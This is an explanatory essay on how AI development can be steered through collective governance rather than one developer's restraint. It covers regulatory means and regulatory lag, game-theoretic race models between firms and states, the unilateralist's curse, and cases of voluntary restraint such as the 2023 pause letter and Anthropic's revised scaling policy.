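# Collective governance of transformative technologies, and the problem of regulating AI that changes faster than law

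## What does it mean to steer a technology?

Collective governance of a technology uses shared norms, industry agreements, laws or treaties to bind many actors at once in how they develop and use it. The alternative is individual restraint, in which one person, company or country holds back without any assurance that others will. In the 2020s the debate over the two has centred on artificial intelligence (AI), especially general-purpose AI, which can write text, produce software and do many other tasks, whereas older programs did one job. Two claims recur in that debate. The first is that the direction of any major innovation depends mostly on collective action and very little on individual restraint. The second is that law, the most forceful collective tool, is poorly suited to AI because the technology changes faster than anyone can make rules and because rule-makers often do not understand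 it.

### What there is to steer

A transformative technology is one that changes how a whole society works, as electricity did and as advanced AI may. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) make "practically irreversible change" the core of the idea, meaning change that no group could undo, however determined, knowledgeable or well resourced. Electricity clearly qualifies, since removing it now would cripple hospitals and trade and probably kill a great many people. The paper then sorts technologies by the breadth and size of the change. Nuclear weapons count as narrowly transformative because they changed war and diplomacy but left much of ordinary life alone. Electricity and the internal combustion engine are a level higher. The top level is for change on the scale of the agricultural and industrial revolutions, which no single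 technology has clearly caused by itself. Nuclear weapons don't meet the whole-society standard, but they are still useful for studying how states handle a dangerous invention.

Steering a technology means changing its speed, its direction, its uses or who has access to it. Stopping it is the extreme case. Timing complicates steering because a technology is easiest to change while its effects are still unknown (the Collingridge dilemma).

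In the most exact treatment of speed, *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a firm that decides how far to scale up a technology that may turn out good or bad. The firm and the regulator learn about the technology's effects as it scales and as time passes, since some side effects appear only later. Scaling is irreversible, and the firm captures more of the gains than society does or bears less of the harm. The regulator, who may know less than the firm, caps scale at each date and adjusts later caps as evidence comes in. The firm faces no penalty below the cap and an infinite one above it. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that if the regulator sets the cap at the level it would itself choose, given what it knows, no other policy gives society a better guaranteed result across all the ways the firm might learn and all the preferences the model allows. Roughly, a firm with a taste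 for risk will go slower than the cap only when caution is worth it for society too. But the model assumes a regulator that already has the power to enforce the cap on a single firm, and leaves out rival firms and countries beyond the regulator's reach.

A technology's direction is distinct from its speed, because two branches can advance equally fast and do very different things. Susskind (2025) traces the economic idea of "directed technological change" to the early twentieth century. Economists then largely ignored it until climate change and automation renewed their interest. In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) ask which properties make an innovation good for workers. In an INET article on the same research, *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, Korinek contrasts driverless vehicles, which could eliminate millions of jobs, with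 AI assistants that guide less skilled workers through complex tasks. Korinek proposes mostly ordinary policies, such as lower taxes on labour and public research funding that favours the second kind of tool. In the Korinek and Stiglitz model, however, once technology has devalued labour past a certain point, redistributing income does more good than steering innovation.

Steering can also combine speed and direction. Sandbrink et al (2024), in *Risk-sensitive innovation*, propose changing the order in which technologies arrive, by delaying those that add risk and bringing forward protective ones or safer substitutes. They cite low-emission energy as a precedent. Someone has to foresee which technologies to delay and which to bring forward, and be able to act on that, and they judge both to be possible only some of the time.

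A rule about uses forbids some of what people do with a technology without changing the technology itself, while a rule about access determines who may have it. Governments without a frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable AI models of its time) have strongly favoured rules about uses. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) found that prohibitions there target what someone does with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. Prohibitions on use can be enforced only after someone has broken them.

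### The means, from one actor's choice to a treaty

The table below lists the available means of steering a technology in rough order. Those further down tend to have wider reach and heavier penalties, and to require more parties to agree first.

| Means | Whom it binds | What happens to a defector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Individual restraint | Only the party that holds back, which can change its mind | Nothing, since nobody else made a promise |
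| Professional norms | Members of a profession who want its approval | Loss of standing; journals and conferences may turn work away |
| Industry agreements | The companies that sign | Bad publicity and pressure from customers or investors |
| National law | Everyone within the state's reach | Fines, orders to withdraw a product, sometimes prison |
| Treaties | States that ratify; companies through those states' laws | Protest, sanctions, or the other parties' withdrawal |

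Individual restraint is the quickest of these because it needs no one else's consent. Its weakness is the collective action problem, in which everyone would gain if everyone held back, but each has a reason not to.

Professional norms reach further, at least among people who care about the profession. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone give the example of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, which in 2020 began requiring researchers to address the broader impacts of their work. The requirement applied to anyone who wanted to publish there, but not to companies that kept their research private.

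*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats the commitments that AI companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit as self-regulation, in which the pressure to comply comes from customers, investors and concern for reputation rather than from law. Lawyers call such commitments soft law, a term that also covers principles and guidelines that governments issue without penalties. According to *Regulatory Markets* (2023), soft law dominated Western discussion of AI governance for most of a decade. *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law* (2021) found many codes of practice but a general lack of accountability for keeping them, and noted that organisations often cited their own guidelines as a reason to do without binding law. Soft law can still shape binding law. The European Union's AI Act, the broadest binding AI statute, takes its definition of an AI system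 from the non-binding principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes.

National law changes the position of a defector most sharply. Under the AI Act a company that engages in a prohibited practice risks a fine of up to 35 million euros or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, the ceiling that *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) reports. Such provisions are the exception. Of those that Schwab and colleagues mapped across twenty jurisdictions, the EU among them, only 22% sit in binding law, and outside the EU they found no binding duty on the developer of a model to evaluate it. (The sample leaves out the United States and China, where companies build most frontier models.)

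Treaties can have the widest reach of any form of governance, but they are the slowest to take effect. The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights opened for signature in September 2024. By October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan but not China. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention does not yet bind anyone because it needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from Council of Europe member states. Once in force, it will apply to companies differently depending on the party. The EU has declared that it will apply the convention to them through the AI Act, and Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles to private actors. Ukraine has promised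 only "other appropriate measures".

### How companies build frontier AI

*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build a frontier model. They first collect and clean an immense quantity of text, images and other data. In pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of connections in its network. Developers then train the model further for particular tasks, build it into a product, release it and keep updating it. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

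The cost of training keeps the number of frontier developers small, so a rule has to reach only a few companies, but most of them answer to only two governments. Lawmakers can also use compute thresholds, which apply a rule once training uses a set amount of computation. The AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk above 10^25 operations, and a California statute of 2025, Senate Bill 53, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26. Training computation is becoming a weaker guide to a model's capability, though, because recent gains have come increasingly from later training and from extra computation when people use the model. Developers can also train a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. Because companies release and update models frequently, the system a regulator examined may differ from the one on sale a few months later. Control over access has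 to come before a company publishes a model's weights, because the weights are a file that anyone can then copy and nobody can recall. Publication also makes it easier for users to remove the safeguards.

### From a statute to an enforceable rule

Legislators usually write laws in general language, so an inspector needs more specific rules to apply. Dudley observes in *Engaging in Regulation* that statutes in the United States are "rarely self-implementing" and leave executive agencies to fill in the details. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* explains that the regulations agencies write under this delegated power have the force of law.

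ATF's *Federal Rulemaking Process*, a guide from the US firearms regulator, sets out the usual route. The agency drafts a proposed rule, approves it internally and sends it to a White House office for review. It then publishes the proposal, takes public comments for at least 30 days, revises the draft and sends it through both reviews again before the rule becomes final. Technical standards often have to follow. A statute might require "appropriate testing" of AI models, but inspectors can't check compliance until engineers and officials settle which tests count and what result is good enough. Only then can an authority with staff and a budget investigate a company, impose a penalty and defend it in court. The EU follows a similar sequence. Its Parliament and member governments pass the law, the European Commission adds guidance, standards bodies write the technical detail, and the Commission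 and national authorities enforce it.

Estimates of how long the American agency stage takes vary. In 2009 GAO, Congress's audit office, found that 16 rules took about four years on average, ranging from roughly one year to nearly fourteen. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) reports that the advocacy group Public Citizen found an average of about two and a half years for economically significant rules. Public Citizen counted from a rule's first appearance on the government's regulatory agenda, and its average rose above four years when the agency had also issued an advance notice. GAO's sample was small and its information limited, and neither figure deserves much weight as a forecast for AI. Revising a rule can be slow too, because Harvard EELP's *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025) notes that an agency must generally repeat the procedure it used to make a rule to amend or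 repeal it.

Agencies can move faster when they have grounds to. According to a 2026 GAO report, they expedited 55 rules during the COVID-19 pandemic, and for 41 of those they invoked "good cause", a legal exception to the normal steps.

Executive orders and court decisions follow other timetables. A US president can sign an order in a day, and the next president can cancel it just as fast. President Trump revoked President Biden's October 2023 order on AI less than fifteen months after it was signed. An order directs federal agencies at once, but it reaches private companies mainly through powers that Congress has already granted. Courts act only when someone brings a case, and judges have to work with existing law. A judge can halt a practice within days by injunction, but a full case with appeals may take years. Still, one ruling can settle a question for everybody. For example, the principle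 that agencies must amend a rule the same way they made it now rests on a 2015 Supreme Court decision interpreting a 1946 statute.

### What would count against the two claims

The claim that technology is steered mostly by collective action would be weaker if there were a clear case of a technology slowing or changing course after one company or country held back and nobody else took on any obligation. It would also be weaker if binding rules turned out to have made little difference, as when a treaty outlaws something its parties had already lost interest in. Perhaps neither restraint nor rules have much effect, and engineering and demand determine how a technology develops. Korinek's article for INET rejects that view as "technological fatalism", but it argues mostly from what policy could do and gives few examples of policy doing it.

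Some cases will be hard to classify because one actor's restraint can start a norm that others later adopt. A fair count would credit individual restraint with changes that occurred before the others took on the obligation, and collective governance with later changes. The historical record may not always be clear enough to separate the two.

The claim about law names two obstacles, lag and ignorance, and each needs its own evidence. Regulatory lag is the delay between a change in technology and the rules that fit it. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) also discusses it, as the "pacing problem". A rule that arrived before the harm and still fitted the systems in use several years later would be evidence against lag as a serious obstacle. The pandemic rules already show that law is not always slow, although the emergency gave those agencies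 a reason to hurry that AI regulators may lack. Evidence against ignorance as an obstacle would be rules that worked even though the people who made them were poorly informed. Koh and Sanguanmoo's theorem shows that this is possible in principle, since their regulator does well with less knowledge than the firm.

Rules may also come late or weak for reasons other than these two obstacles. The industry may have won over its regulator (regulatory capture), and Carvão and colleagues note that capture can work through the industry's greater expertise, which makes it hard to distinguish from ignorance. Or governments may not want to impose binding rules. The survey by Schwab and colleagues fits this explanation fairly well. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had already written provisions in at least three of the four areas examined, but most of those provisions have no legal force. However,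 none of the twenty hosts a frontier developer, so a lack of leverage may explain the non-binding provisions as much as unwillingness does.

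## Why might one developer's restraint not be enough?

The argument against relying on individual restraint has four premises. The first company to build a more capable AI system gains an advantage. Taking care slows a company down. Any great harm from a dangerous system falls on everyone, including the companies that took care. And no company can be sure that its rivals will hold back if it does. If all four are true, a careful company gives up its place in the market and gets little safety in return, because a less careful rival builds the dangerous system anyway. But each premise holds only under certain conditions, and small changes in those conditions alter the conclusion.

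### Testing the premises

A company that leads can keep its methods secret, make it hard for customers to switch, and secure scarce chips, data and researchers before others do. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, think these advantages are plausible for AI but don't assume they exist. (All three worked at OpenAI, a frontier developer, at the time.) Late entrants can build on the leader's research, learn more about the market and wait until the law is clearer, and some of the business research that Askell and her coauthors cite concludes that arriving late is often better. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, analyze when firms release AI products. They find that an advantage to being first leads firms to release too early, but that firms may also wait for a rival to experiment, and then too few enter.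 So being first helps a company mainly where the prize is large and a lead is hard to copy.

Some scholars doubt that even great powers benefit from racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking on most or all tasks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against Racing to AGI*, argue that supporters of racing overestimate its private benefits and underestimate its risks. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, deny that the United States and China are in a real race. But a government that believes being first is decisive will race even if it is wrong.

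Taking care usually slows development. Testing takes time, a company may have to delay or abandon a product, and chips that run safety experiments can't train the next model. But an accident could cause a public backlash that delays a company more than testing would have. A company or country with a long lead can also take more care without falling behind. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the United States should build such a lead and then use part of it to improve safety, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which also notes that he assumed Washington would treat safety as an important goal. The plan also gives rivals who see a country trying to build a lead a reason to speed up.

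The premise about shared harm conflates harm to the public with harm to the companies. Askell and colleagues give the example of biased software for assessing defendants before trial, which mostly hurts the defendants rather than the courts that buy it. A company may neglect that kind of harm even without pressure from rivals, and the companies have no common interest in agreeing to prevent it. They face a collective action problem only if they would prefer that all of them took care, as they would if carelessness could cause a catastrophe that destroyed every company's business. But if a faulty product hurts a company's own customers and they can tell, the company loses sales, so it has enough reason to be careful on its own.

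Slowing down does not automatically reduce harm. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assumes that existing systems pose some danger in every month of use. Under that assumption, a slower pace means more months of exposure, so it lowers the total risk only if safety research makes enough progress in the extra time.

The premise that companies are uncertain about their rivals is the easiest to accept, because companies develop models in private before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, show that a longer delay between developing a capability and revealing it makes mutual restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that abandons restraint can build a larger lead before its rival notices. But companies deal with one another year after year, so they have a chance to build trust and a reason to fear retaliation.

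### Two companies and two games

Suppose two companies, Alpha and Beta, are working on the same kind of system, and each can be careful or rush. The table gives the value of each outcome, first to Alpha and then to Beta, in two games. The numbers are illustrative.

| What the companies do | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both are careful | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Alpha rushes, Beta is careful | 4, 1 | 3, 1 |
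| Alpha is careful, Beta rushes | 1, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Both rush | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

In a prisoner's dilemma between two developers, Alpha and Beta, Alpha does better by rushing whatever Beta does, so game theorists say that rushing "dominates". If Beta is careful, rushing earns Alpha 4 instead of 3, and if Beta rushes, it earns Alpha 2 instead of 1. Beta is in the same position, so both rush and get 2 each, although they would each get 3 if both were careful. If Alpha alone holds back, its payoff falls from 2 to 1 while Beta's rises from 2 to 4, and Beta has no more reason to be careful than before.

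A penalty for rushing makes care the better choice once it exceeds 1, the amount a company gains by rushing. With a penalty of 1.5, a company facing a careful rival earns 3 by being careful and 2.5 by rushing. Facing a rushing rival, it earns 1 by being careful and 0.5 by rushing. Both companies are then careful, and neither pays the penalty. If an inspector catches only half of those who rush, the fine has to exceed 2. The penalty also has to apply to both companies. If it applies only to Alpha, Alpha is careful, Beta rushes, and Alpha earns 1, less than it would with no rule. A company could therefore sincerely oppose a national law and support the same rule as an international one.

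Repeated competition can deter companies from rushing even without a penalty. Suppose each company stays careful until the other rushes, and then rushes in every later round. A company that rushes now gains 1 but loses 1 in each later round, so it loses overall if it expects more than one further round, which is the case whenever the chance of each next round is above one half. The threat doesn't work, however, if one company might win so decisively that there are no later rounds.

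In the assurance game, or "stag hunt", rushing is the better choice only if the other company rushes. Against a careful rival, care earns 4 and rushing earns 3. Against a rival that rushes, care earns 1 and rushing earns 2. With these numbers, each company will be careful if it thinks the chance that the other will be careful is above 50%. Good information about its rival is enough, without any threat of punishment. But if each expects the other to rush, both will, and neither can then do better by changing course alone. The worse it is to be the only careful company, the more trust each needs. If that outcome were worth −5 instead of 1, each company would have to be more than 87.5% sure that the other would be careful.

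### Why it matters which game AI companies are in

If AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, somebody has to change their payoffs, most obviously through a law with penalties, but in an assurance game it may be enough for them to show one another what they are doing. If Alpha can convince Beta that it is certain to be careful, Beta's best response in the assurance game is to be careful too, and both companies' payoffs rise from 2 to 4 without any agreement. One company's restraint therefore achieves little only if the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma or cannot make their restraint believable.

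Public statements can't show which game AI developers are in. Fudenberg and Koh report that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development of AI capabilities, and that the heads of several rival companies soon voiced support. Executives would say this in either game, because in both games everyone prefers that all companies be careful rather than that all rush. The games differ in what a company would do if it knew that all its rivals were holding back, and frontier developers have not been in that position.

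The answer also depends on how dangerous the companies think the technology is. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay by a philosophy teacher, disputes the usual label and includes a calculator where readers can enter their own estimates of the danger. Subtracting 2 from both companies' payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma whenever either rushes, to represent the risk of a disaster that hits both, turns it into an assurance game. Each company still gets 3 if both are careful. If only one rushes, it gets 2 and the other gets −1, and if both rush, each gets 0. Any shared loss above 1 would also produce an assurance game.

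A company that is certain its rival will rush can ignore the shared loss, however large, because it will bear that loss whether or not it rushes too. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) centres its argument on this point, against the common intuition that a big enough disaster must deter a race. The argument is sound for a company that regards its rival's rush as inevitable, but much weaker for one that thinks its rival might hold back.

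### What makes cooperation more likely

Askell and colleagues use the same kind of payoff table to identify five factors that favour cooperation. The last column below applies them to the prisoner's dilemma between Alpha and Beta.

| Factor | Meaning | What would have to change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High trust | Each company expects the other to be careful | Beliefs, not payoffs |
| Shared upside | Joint care is worth more | The 3 for joint care rises |
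| Low exposure | Being the only careful company costs less | The 1 rises |
| Low advantage | Rushing alone gains less | The 4 falls |
| Shared downside | Joint rushing is worse | The 2 falls |

The assurance game differs from the prisoner's dilemma in only two ways, with more shared upside and less advantage to rushing alone. Trust decides the outcome in the assurance game, but it makes no difference in the prisoner's dilemma with these numbers, because rushing is better by exactly 1 at every level of trust. Askell and colleagues add that trust tends to produce more trust, and distrust more distrust. They also note that any solution to a prisoner's dilemma would solve an assurance game, but not the reverse. A lawmaker who doesn't know which game the companies are in would therefore be safer using penalties than relying on information sharing, though penalties require more political agreement.

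Drug companies, like AI companies, gain by reaching the market early, but they have not abandoned safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that regulation, lawsuits and customers make drug companies bear more of the cost of their failures. They expect these pressures to be weaker for AI because customers can't easily judge whether a complex model is safe, many of the harms are diffuse, and a large enough disaster would cost more than any company could pay.

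An industry can also police itself, with mixed results. The American nuclear industry's inspection body has a better reputation than the chemical industry's programme, Responsible Care, possibly because the nuclear body has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose real sanctions. For AI, Askell and colleagues suggest correcting false beliefs about rivals' interests, joint safety research, more openness to oversight, and rewards for meeting safety standards. They concede that their table simplifies cooperation, since companies can be more or less careful and may fall short without meaning to.

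### The choice between two states

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon of RAND (2025) apply similar reasoning to two countries, with the United States and China in mind. In their model, each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one with less attention to risk. Exactly one country then develops AGI and receives a payoff of A, while the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both bear a cost c, representing the added risk of catastrophe.

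If its rival keeps to the baseline pace, a country that accelerates gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than c, and in a coordination game structured like the assurance game if c is larger. Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, so the gain from accelerating is 2. Joint restraint is worth 6 to each country. If c is 1, accelerating alone is worth 7 and restraint breaks down. If c is 3, accelerating alone is worth 5, so neither country wants to accelerate first. Joint acceleration is stable in both cases, because a country whose rival has accelerated bears c whether or not it accelerates too.

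Abraham and colleagues also let the countries invest over many rounds. In each round there is a probability p that AGI does not arrive, and the countries collect ordinary returns on their investment in the meantime. Call the return C when both keep to the baseline pace, and F for a country that accelerates alone. For countries that stick to one pace until the end, joint restraint is stable if

((1 − p)/p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F.

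With the numbers above and c = 1, the expression in square brackets equals 1. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, restraint can be sustained as long as C exceeds F by more than about 0.11. If the chance is 80%, C has to exceed F by more than 4. So when the prize outweighs the risk, restraint becomes harder to sustain as AGI appears to get closer, which is probably when it would matter most.

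Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the model leaves out a good deal. It has only two players, assumes that governments control their companies, and keeps the cost c the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Perhaps its most doubtful assumption is that both countries have the same view of the danger. Suppose one government puts c at 1 and the other at 3. The less worried government accelerates whatever the other does. The more worried one, knowing this, does better by accelerating too, so a disagreement about the risk can start a race that only one government wanted. More evidence about the danger could help, but only if both governments accept it, and each would still need a way to verify what the other was doing.

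### Races among several firms

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race among several companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the risk of "doom" but delays arrival. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three researchers work, says the model assumes an enormous prize for being first and a possibility of catastrophe if someone builds AGI unsafely.

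More competition makes this race more dangerous. A firm without rivals would hurry only to enjoy the benefits of AGI sooner. A firm with rivals may also lose the prize, so it moves resources from safety to speed. When more firms share the same total resources, the industry puts more into speed, and the chance of doom once AGI arrives goes up. In a different model, Gan finds that each firm may devote a smaller share of its computing power to research as the number of firms grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

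Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size above which firms race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Racing can be rational in that case. Suppose AGI has a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe in which every firm loses 10, and that otherwise the winner gains 8 and the others get nothing. Winning is then worth 0.4 × 8 − 0.6 × 10, or −2.8, so every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, an outcome worth 0. But letting a rival win is worth −6, because the firm faces the same risk of catastrophe with no chance of the gain. A firm therefore races unless it trusts the others to hold back, and in that respect the example is an assurance game.

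The result may explain why some executives warn about AI and ask for regulation while investing billions in it. Bueno de Mesquita tells UChicago Harris that calls for regulation may be partly self-interested, because a common rule relieves each firm of the pressure to cut safety to keep up.

A government that limits firms' resources, such as computing power, could delay AGI but make its arrival more dangerous. In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the size of the market. In a small market, firms with more resources spend enough of them on safety to lower the chance of doom once AGI arrives, so a limit would raise that chance. Above a critical market size, a limit would lower it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers or a cautious public developer can sometimes work better than limits, though a policy of reducing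 the number of competitors would be hard to reconcile with antitrust law.

A finding reported by UChicago Harris counts against the strong claim that only collective action can steer a technology. If one company can convincingly commit itself to more safety and a slower pace, its competitors should slow down too, even without a formal agreement, and all of them may end up better off. The careful firm gives its rivals less reason to hurry, and they can put some of what they save into safety.

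The finding depends on rivals believing that the company will stay slow even when the prize is within reach and its investors object. A statement of good intentions is unlikely to convince them. A company might bind itself through its charter or a contract, but a court would then have to enforce the promise, so the restraint would no longer be purely individual. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that commitment devices help in some environments but not all.

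Gan compares such restraint with a common rule in a model of three competing labs. The labs start with AI that automates machine learning engineering and work toward AI that surpasses top human scientists in every field. If they race, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule limits how much computing power each lab may devote to capability research, it takes 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%. If one lab adopts the slower pace alone, the other two slow down only partly, and the risk falls by less than it would under the rule. Gan cautions that rivals' responses depend on how the prize works, and that they may not slow down at all.

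These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. The 75% comes from a scenario by a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. Gan sets the strength of competition at whatever level makes the labs devote half of their computing power to research, so the model isn't evidence that real labs care that much about winning. It is more useful for comparing remedies. Requiring every lab to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety lowers the risk only to 53.6%, because the labs keep racing. If every lab published its findings immediately, they would slow to the same pace as under the common rule, because none could get ahead. Real publication is slower and less complete, and it would also help foreign rivals.

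It also matters which company holds back. In the model by Fudenberg and Koh, danger depends on how far the more advanced of two firms is ahead of the state of safety research. If the firms are level and one pauses, the other carries on and the danger grows as before. If a firm with a clear lead pauses, safety research gains ground until the follower catches up. What happens next depends on the size of the danger:

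- When the danger is low, permanent restraint by both firms is not stable, and they race.
- At intermediate levels, racing and restraint are both stable, so expectations decide.
- When it is high, racing is no longer stable, even though the firms care only about their own profits.

A firm can therefore sometimes pause alone and benefit from its rival's wish to survive. Unlike in the argument that shared catastrophe cancels out, the two firms here can watch and respond to each other over time, and each has continuing profits to lose. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain but never eliminates the possibility of a race.

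### The most optimistic actor

Even without competition, one careful developer may achieve little because of what Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named the unilateralist's curse. Suppose several laboratories could each publish a discovery that might be useful or dangerous. Each estimates the net benefit, with some error, and publishes if its estimate is positive. If the discovery is in fact harmful, the laboratory that most overestimates the benefit determines whether it is published. This can happen even if none of them is greedy or reckless. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that each actor defer to some extent to the judgement of the group, for instance by following a majority. Such a shared norm would already be a form of collective governance.

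If n actors decide independently and each goes ahead with probability p, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is 10%, that chance is 41% with five actors and 65% with ten. If one of the actors definitely holds back, the chances fall to 34% and 61%.

The gain is smaller still if the actors differ. If four companies each have a 2% chance of going ahead and a fifth has a 40% chance, the chance that at least one does is 45%. That falls to 44% if one of the cautious companies rules it out, but to 8% if the incautious one does. The companies most willing to hold back are likely to be the ones whose restraint lowers the overall chance least.

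An assurance game, in which each company would be careful if it expected the others to be, gets harder with more players. If a single company that rushes is enough to spoil the outcome, each company has to trust all of the others. When a company has four rivals, each 90% likely to be careful, the chance that all four are careful is 66% if they decide independently. With nine such rivals the chance is 39%, which is too low if the company needs at least a 50% chance to justify being careful itself.

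These calculations hold only if the actors are independent, which AI developers clearly aren't. They read much of the same research, hire from the same pool of people and watch one another's releases. If ten companies always reached the same decision, the chance that at least one went ahead would be 10%, not 65%. With partial agreement, it would be in between. Dependence can also raise the chance, because one company's withdrawal may leave a gap in the market that tempts another to fill it. With five companies, the chance that at least one went ahead could then be as high as 50%. Assuming independence also rules out the effect that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found, in which one firm's credible commitment slows its rivals. The formula is therefore a better guide when rivals can't see a company's restraint or don't believe in it.

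## What has voluntary restraint by AI companies achieved?

In theory, a company that holds back can slow its rivals if they believe it will keep holding back, and a pause by a clear leader can give safety research time to catch up. AI companies have made and revised promises since 2023, and have occasionally kept them, so there are now enough cases to compare the theory with what happened.

### From an open letter to a rewritten policy

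In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The signers wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key companies, and they asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies didn't agree quickly. Tens of thousands of people eventually signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

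No leading developer announced a pause. Elon Musk signed the letter and launched a new developer, xAI, the same year. In April that year, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the company was not then training GPT-5, but he didn't present this as a response to the letter. The episode is only weak evidence about individual restraint, because the signers asked for a joint pause and could not assure any company that the others would join.

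At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, sixteen companies, including one from China, signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. Each promised to publish a framework stating what level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. But each company chose its own thresholds, judged for itself whether a model had crossed them, and could rewrite its framework at any time. The commitments did produce documents that outsiders could read and compare. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in 2025.

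Anthropic did so in February 2026. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, sorted models into safety levels and set precautions for each. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to take the precautions. Apart from an exception for extreme emergencies, the promise did not depend on what rivals did.

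The third version dropped that promise. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and moves the most demanding safeguards into the industry recommendations. Anthropic still expects to delay development, but only if it believes both that it leads the field and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Anthropic replaced the old commitment with one to publish regular risk reports and a set of safety goals.

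Anthropic said it made the revision because tests for dangerous capabilities were too imprecise to show clearly when a model crossed a threshold, governments had not moved towards regulation, and one company could not meet the strictest security requirements by itself. It also argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That last reason is the collective action problem, and the revision is probably the clearest case of competition weakening one company's restraint. But competition doesn't fully explain the revision, because imprecise tests would have made the old promise hard to apply even for a company without rivals.

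The revision also matters for the theory that one firm's credible commitment slows the others. Any rival that doubted in 2023 that Anthropic would keep its promise once doing so became expensive was right. A policy that a company can amend on its own is a statement of its present intentions, which gives competitors little reason to slow down.

### Anthropic's argument about pausing alone

Marina Favaro and Jack Clark extended this reasoning in June 2026 in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. They discuss recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors with little human input. Anthropic's model Claude already writes more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, and Favaro and Clark think full automation could arrive before most institutions are ready. They would like the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development.

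They think one company could pause immediately, but that this "accomplishes much less" than a joint pause because it changes which company is in front without starting the wider deliberation they consider missing. If it only lets the least cautious developers catch up, it could make everyone less safe. For a pause to be worth much, several well-funded developers in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to check on the others. Someone would also need to settle in advance what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides disputes. Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if the other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too, but it gives up nothing by saying this until the others stop.

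Only the leading company can delay the AI frontier by pausing alone. If its rivals' pace doesn't depend on what it does, the delay can last at most as long as its lead. For example, if a company three months ahead stops for two months, the frontier stands still for two months. If it stops for six, a rival takes over after three. The delay would be longer if rivals depend on copying the leader, and shorter if the leader's customers and researchers move to them. It may or may not be long enough for safety research to make use of it.

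Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, suggested a narrower kind of restraint a few days after the essay appeared. In a thread reproduced by Willison (2026), he proposes that the company with the top-ranked model should agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else should have access to it. Howard claims that the frontier would then stop advancing "by definition". That doesn't follow, because a second company could use the leader's model to build a better one. The second company would then have to stop using its own best model for research while a third caught up, so the frontier would keep advancing as companies took turns leading.

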